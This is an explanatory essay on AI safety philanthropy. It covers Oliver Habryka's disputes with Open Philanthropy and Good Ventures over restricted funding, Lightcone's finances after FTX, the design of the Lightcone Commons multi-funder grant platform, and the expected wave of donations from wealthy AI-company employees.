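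Lightspeed was meant to solve a practical problem Habryka called "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will fund a project first, and the project meanwhile gets nothing. In Lightspeed's 2023 round, which had a budget of $5 million, donors assigned budgets to evaluators, and each evaluator ranked the projects as if no one else were giving. The software then refunded any overlap. If four evaluators each gave the same group $1,000, the group received $1,000 in total and each evaluator got $750 back to spend on their next choice. This repeated until there was almost nothing left to refund. A new donor could join without building a foundation or worrying about duplicating another donor's grant.

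A commenter objected that Tallinn already wanted to give through these programmes, so he was the natural person to pay for them. The commenter added that if Open Philanthropy supplied the money, it would only be giving its own funds through intermediaries, and the field would depend on it just as much. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs, to open the system to other donors, and not for money to give away. He conceded that leaving Tallinn to pay was "not a crazy decision".

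He thought the discouragement had done more damage than the refusal. His evidence of the discouragement is thin and comes mostly from casual conversations with Open Philanthropy staff and people close to them. He had a strong sense that his grantmakers considered the work a waste of time and money. They had never asked what it would cost, so he guessed they had dismissed it early on.

Moskovitz wrote sympathetically that he and Habryka both wanted more varied funding, and that he was sorry to hear Open Philanthropy "may have" dissuaded him. He agreed that they had recently lost valuable time, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it. He did not confirm what staff had told Habryka, and probably could not have.

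Open Philanthropy treated another alternative funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, much better. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was supplying a substantial part of the fund's budget, and the fund's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy staff proposed ways to make the fund more independent. The chair agreed to step down, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a temporary match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. It excluded very large donors from the match so that the fund would not start depending on them instead. The fund had used up the match by December.

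This fits the view that staff wanted more funders but did not think much of Habryka's projects better than it fits a general policy of discouraging rivals. But in 2024 Habryka listed the Long-Term Future Fund among the organisations that could not get Open Philanthropy money.

### More donors, or more institutions?

Nobody in the June thread defended having a single large funder. The disagreement was about whether new donors should work through Open Philanthropy.

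Berger said Open Philanthropy was open to funding the abandoned areas if a new donor wanted to work with it, and planned to look for such donors. Moskovitz wanted Good Ventures to become one important donor among several. He argued that his power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other funding, not from its formal structure, and he offered to leave the board or expand it so that his vote counted for less. He said that, as far as he knew, he did not get in the way of other donors who already gave through Open Philanthropy.

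Habryka doubted that a new donor would free Open Philanthropy's staff from thinking about Moskovitz's reputation, even when they were advising someone else. The donor would almost certainly be smaller than Good Ventures, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whose money had paid for what. Habryka's best guess was that if a donor arrived with more than about $200 million, some staff should leave and set up a separate organisation, which could still share its thinking with Open Philanthropy. A commenter called his view "moderately too pessimistic", because many think tanks had started with one funder and later built a reputation of their own.

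Moskovitz pointed out that separate institutions had not protected him before. FTX had its own foundation, but after FTX collapsed, outsiders still saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. Habryka concluded instead that if people would blame Moskovitz for another donor's choices anyway, that donor should work somewhere Moskovitz couldn't influence.

The endowment a commenter had proposed would separate them further, because Good Ventures would have no say after handing over the money. Moskovitz expected critics to blame him anyway, as they had over Chesa Boudin. Habryka accepted this, and disliked using intermediaries to hide a connection. He favoured an endowment because it would let other people make some of the decisions, regardless of who was blamed. He had advocated one for years but thought it was now too late. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years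 if real plurality proved impossible.

Another commenter pointed out that all of these remedies have a drawback. A single cautious funder can keep money away from projects that might embarrass everyone, while new donors may be less careful. FTX, for example, had quickly funded things that later made the whole movement look bad. The commenter wanted both better public relations and more funders, but did not expect to get both. Moskovitz replied that spreading grants across donors would reduce some risks some of the time and, more importantly to him, share the work of making and defending decisions. A single funder's loss of control is largely what Habryka wants, because he objects to letting one donor's tolerance for embarrassment set the limits for a field.

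Habryka later built Lightcone Commons, a platform for several funders. Austin Chen, who started an incubator for effective altruist and AI safety software, recorded a conversation with him about plans for such a system. In the conversation, Habryka called philanthropy "one of the most cursed games".

### Is the whole portfolio harmful?

Habryka also made a much stronger claim in June 2024. He wrote that the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world", especially after the cuts, and was confident that the vast majority of readers would disagree. That claim doesn't follow from the gatekeeping argument, because a dominant funder could exclude good people unfairly and still do far more good than harm.

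Habryka gave his reasons in several discussions. He objected to spending millions to grow effective altruism and AI safety without supporting places where their members could argue honestly and learn from mistakes, and compared this to a manager who ruins a company by hiring too fast. He thought Open Philanthropy could have done more to prevent the FTX disaster, or at least to limit the damage. He believed its policy work had been harmful and would probably continue to be. He also thought its silence about its real constraints had left people with false beliefs about the field and less able to trust each other.

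Most of these are reasons to think that Open Philanthropy did less good than it could have. To show that its overall effect was negative, he would also have to show that the damage outweighs the good done by its research, training and large global health programmes, which he did not attempt. He praised its work on lead poisoning and said he knew less about global health. He answered in the June thread that getting some things wrong can "flip the sign" of an organisation's effect even when it gets many others right. That is possible for AI, where he fears well-meant spending may speed up dangerous technology, but his argument is only about what could happen.

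Habryka criticises Open Philanthropy itself as well as Good Ventures. After the release of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a LessWrong commenter summarised him as saying that Open Philanthropy would do a fine job without its main donor's limits. Habryka corrected this, saying he thought its net effect was bad even allowing for those limits, though he was "much less confident" of that. He also guessed that an Open Philanthropy still run by Karnofsky would probably be good for the world, though it too would have been the field's dominant funder.

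## What happened to Lightcone and to the funding after 2024?

Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support in two steps, around April 2023 and in 2024, and had shrunk by more than half before the second. It had been funded mostly by grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), plus a large amount from the FTX Future Fund in 2022, according to its answer to a forum question, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* *Lightcone Infrastructure*, an entry in the unofficial database Longterm Wiki, lists two Open Philanthropy grants from September 2022 totaling $4.5 million over two years. The entry is labeled "failed source check", so the figure is only a rough guide.

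The database describes those grants as general support, which Lightcone could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy first told Habryka that it would fund LessWrong but none of his other projects. This came at a bad time because Lightcone had borrowed from Jaan Tallinn to buy a $16.5 million hotel property in Berkeley, which it turned into Lighthaven, and FTX had encouraged it to expand fast. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone returned about half of what the Future Fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka (2024) wrote that Lightcone went from an $8 million-a-year organisation to a $3 million one during this period.

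Open Philanthropy can't have caused all of that fall. If the database is right, Open Philanthropy's grants averaged $2.25 million a year, less than half of the $5 million that Lightcone cut, and would still have been paying out in 2023.

The second step cut off funding for LessWrong too. Habryka told donors in late 2024 that Good Ventures would not accept any further recommendation to fund Lightcone. He also described the rule more precisely than he had elsewhere, saying that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for a project involved in almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if the project had a strong case on other grounds. He thought the exact limits on what could be funded were still being worked out, but that Lightcone was clearly outside them. This version of the rule excludes organisations because of their work, which is closer to what staff had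 reportedly told him than to his broader claim about identities and associations.

Open Philanthropy's staff do not seem to have thought LessWrong was failing. Eli Rose, a grantmaker there who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, wrote publicly that LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, had been strongly positive for his team's goals. In a 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy had also asked people it thought were doing good work in areas such as AI safety what had helped them get there. From their answers it estimated a cost of $46 per "impact point" for LessWrong and $88 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. SPARC, the summer programme that Habryka says also lost its funding, had the lowest cost, at $9. The survey measured only benefits, so high scores would not have reassured Moskovitz if he was worried about the harm a community might do.

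### Who replaced the money?

Habryka roughly estimated that Lightcone had one sixth of its 2022 funding left, treating its three big funders as equal. Two no longer funded it, and the third, SFF, would give half as much as before because Tallinn would hold back half of his future donations until he had recovered $1.29 million. He and a partner organisation had advanced $1.7 million towards a settlement with the FTX estate.

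Some of Lightcone's other difficulties came from Habryka's position in the field. About half of the recommenders who advise SFF on grants usually had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. Lightcone had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, because Habryka spent 10–20% of his time helping to run it. He was confident that the fund would otherwise have viewed an application favourably.

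Private donors made up the shortfall. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023. In late 2024, when Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, Habryka asked the public for $3 million to cover the next year. Lightcone received about $3.1 million in donations over that year, almost exactly the amount it spent beyond its own income. Most of that income came from Lighthaven, which earned about $3.2 million from events in 2025 and cost $3.6 million, including interest. LessWrong has no comparable source of income. Habryka estimated that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, while the site cost more than $1 million.

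Lightcone therefore survived, but it had to ask for donations again a year later. Habryka wanted to raise $3 million, and Lightcone needed about $2 million to keep going. If he raised less than $1.4 million, he expected to close the organisation and sell Lighthaven. One reader suggested halving salaries, which averaged about $230,000. Another, Mikhail Samin, advised against donating, partly because LessWrong cost much less to run than Lightcone as a whole.

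Rethink Priorities had an easier time than Lightcone. It had lost support for particular lines of research, but it did not report that Good Ventures had ruled out the whole organisation. The Navigation Fund, which had promised to help a whole class of animal charities, replaced part of Rethink Priorities' lost animal welfare funding, whereas Lightcone had to persuade its donors one at a time.

### What did Good Ventures reopen?

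On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures had relaxed its limits on digital minds and some other areas. At the time, staff were still deciding which programme digital minds work belonged in and whether to invite applications. Good Ventures would consider the additional right-of-centre AI policy work and the smaller areas only case by case.

Berger did not regard this as a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors and expected to find money for the best projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. It was still a clear reversal on digital minds, which Moskovitz had used in June 2024 as an example of work that could damage the wider movement. Berger did not explain why the donors' limits had changed in less than a year and a half.

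Berger did not mention rationality community building, insects or wild animals, though this doesn't prove that those restrictions remained. But later that year Habryka was still telling donors that Lightcone's former funders stayed away because of political and institutional constraints rather than doubts about its work.

### Habryka's case against professional grantmakers

By 2026 Habryka was criticising philanthropy much more generally. In his conversation with Chen, he described a problem that faces anyone who gives away a fortune. The donor is busy and has to trust someone else to spend the money on projects whose results are hard to measure. The adviser, meanwhile, has reasons to recommend grants that will please the donor and keep the money coming. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Many donors respond by hiring an old friend, who may be trustworthy but know little about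 the work. (An AI prepared the transcript, and Chen warns that its edits sometimes distort what the speakers meant, so the gist is more reliable than the wording.)

Habryka thinks GiveWell once had a good answer, which was to publish its reasoning so that donors could check it. He believes this later helped Moskovitz trust Open Philanthropy. In his view, Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has largely stopped doing this. He said its staff now explain many grants as ways of putting themselves in a better position to direct future money, or of protecting their funders' reputations. He also doubts that grantmaking should be a full-time profession, because full-time grantmakers don't get to try things themselves. He thought Open Philanthropy had worked best when many of its staff spent part of their time on research and published it.

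Anyone can check whether an organisation publishes its reasoning, but it is harder to check what its staff say about their motives. Habryka did not name a grant that had gone wrong for the reasons he gave.

He expects the same problem to affect a new group of donors, the AI company employees who have become rich from their shares. Chen had heard that they might give about $100 million in 2026 and $10 billion in 2027, and Habryka found the larger figure plausible. Both understood that many Anthropic employees planned to give through Longview, an organisation that advises wealthy donors. Habryka thought Longview's advice would probably be better than most, but that it favoured grants that looked credible and were easy to explain, and so missed most of the value. He also accused some effective altruists of overpraising Longview because they feared that the money would otherwise never reach charity.

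Habryka predicted that many of these donors would feel "burned" within a year or two, when they found out that advisers had hidden potential grants from them for fear of seeming weird or angering another funder. He gives a similar account of Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz. If he is right, the problem is the relationship between donors and advisers, and replacing Moskovitz would not have solved it.

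Habryka had even fallen out with parts of SFF, whose system he had helped build. SFF lets selected people make "speculation grants", quick payments to projects that can't wait for the main round. He said that in 2026 SFF suddenly blocked these grants for advocacy organisations, leaving about 25 groups waiting for between $3 million and $10 million. He told Chen that this had pushed him to start his own platform.

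### How Lightcone Commons works

Habryka (2026) announced the platform in July in *Lightcone Commons*. Each evaluator, a person or group who recommends grants, draws up a funding order. It starts with the project that should get the first dollar and moves to the next project once money would do more good there. Funders make similar lists, which can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might give the first $500,000 to one evaluator's choices and then divide the rest between the choices of two others.

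When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose one has $10 million and would give the project up to $100,000, while the other has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays about $66,700 and the smaller one $33,300. Only the smaller funder wants to give the last $50,000, so it pays all of that, for a total of about $83,300. It pays more than the larger funder because it values the project more, but it saves about $66,700 compared with funding the full $150,000 alone.

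The platform charges 3% on top of each grant, and the evaluators who recommend it get another 2%. On this project that would be $4,500 and $3,000. Funders who give large amounts pay lower rates.

Habryka's answer to the problem of trust is to show funders the applications, most of the evaluations and a simulation of where the money would go before they commit anything. They can leave if the results look bad. He also relies on them to notice a kind of cheating that the software can't prevent, in which an evaluator who expects others to pay for a popular project leaves it off her list to save her budget for her own favourites. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that anyone gaming the system would be too obvious to get away with it. He was an evaluator in the first round, so he had a stake in its success.

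Mowshowitz had also worked on SFF's 2026 round, where recommenders were supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications. He consistently spent more, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know well. Habryka's comparison was a little unfair to SFF at first. A commenter who knew SFF's process pointed out under the launch post that recommenders could admit applications that had not won a speculation grant, and Habryka softened his wording.

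No funder or evaluator on the platform can block another's grant, so an objection costs a group only the objector's share. This is the platform's clearest difference from the arrangement Habryka had criticised, in which one donor's objections could shut a group out of most of the available money.

But Habryka has considerable power over the platform. He is an evaluator and chooses the others, except those whom funders bring. His staff give every application a star rating before the evaluators read it, and a commenter asked how much this would influence where the money went. Lightcone can also refuse to pass on a grant through its own legal entities, although the funder can then pay the grantee directly. The first evaluators included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was on Habryka's 2024 list of organisations that Open Philanthropy would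 no longer fund. A donor with very different views could bring another evaluator but would have to find that person themselves.

### Why did Moskovitz join?

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders put in the same amount. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund each offered about $2 million, and two individuals offered about $300,000 together.

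Without Moskovitz's, the offers alongside Tallinn's total about $9.3 million, slightly less than Tallinn required, so Moskovitz may have helped unlock twice as much money from Tallinn as he offered himself. The two men accounted for about three fifths of the planned money, so the platform was starting with the kind of dependence on a few people that it was meant to reduce.

Moskovitz was evidently willing to work with Habryka, and even to pay him. At the standard rate, $5 million in grants would bring Lightcone $150,000 in fees. Moskovitz had also agreed to share a platform with donors whose choices he could not veto. In 2024 he had expected critics to blame him for other people's grants despite any formal separation, so he had probably become less worried about such associations or decided to put up with them.

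Moskovitz's pledge is much weaker evidence about what he will fund. He can choose his own evaluators and projects, and could take part without giving anything to rationality community building. Habryka listed the money under Moskovitz's name and did not mention a change in Good Ventures' rules. The $10 million is also a small sum for Moskovitz, less than 2% of the $600 million a year that Habryka thought Good Ventures was giving through Open Philanthropy in 2024.

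It may have helped that the platform required little of his time, since he had complained that attention was scarcer than money. Habryka thinks a funder needs only two or three hours to decide if they bring an evaluator they trust, about ten if they have to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about fifty if they want to pick projects directly.

Funders could change their amounts until the end of the round, so the July list shows intended grants rather than payments. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced on its website that the first round's grants were decided. Habryka had planned another round of similar size every three months, with growth over time. The $35 million a quarter reported in the later interview would be 40% above the top of his first estimate.

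The platform's growth would matter for Lightcone as well as its grantees. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked why anyone should trust a funding coordinator that always seemed close to bankruptcy. With four $20 million rounds a year, the 3% fee would bring in $2.4 million, more than the $2 million Lightcone needed from donors for 2026. Lightcone would keep only part of this, because the platform has its own costs and large funders pay less. But some of its income would no longer depend on yearly appeals.

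### More donors, but a shared risk

Later in 2026 EA Funds, which houses several donor-supported funds, announced that it was closing the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the planned funders of Lightcone Commons' first round. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. A single round of Lightcone Commons could give away about half that amount. A new Transformative AI Fund would take over much of the old fund's work with small, early projects. It began with about $1 million and hoped to raise much more.

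EA Funds reasoned that money would soon be plentiful and organisations able to use it would be scarce. It cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give to all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving had already begun to spend in anticipation, raising its 2026 commitment to GiveWell-recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. It cited the larger sums it expected from Good Ventures and others, and called the increase a one-off surge. The $1 billion commitment alone is well above Habryka's 2024 estimate of Good Ventures' total annual giving through Open Philanthropy.

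If even a small part of the new money reaches AI safety, Good Ventures will matter much less to people it won't fund. But the new donors would not have the independence from one another that Habryka and Moskovitz hoped for in 2024, because so much of their wealth comes from the same few companies. Anthropic had listed its shares by 26 November 2026, when Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but would personally have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily invested in AI. If so, a crash could hurt the old and new funders at the same time, leaving grantees with no unaffected group of donors to turn to.
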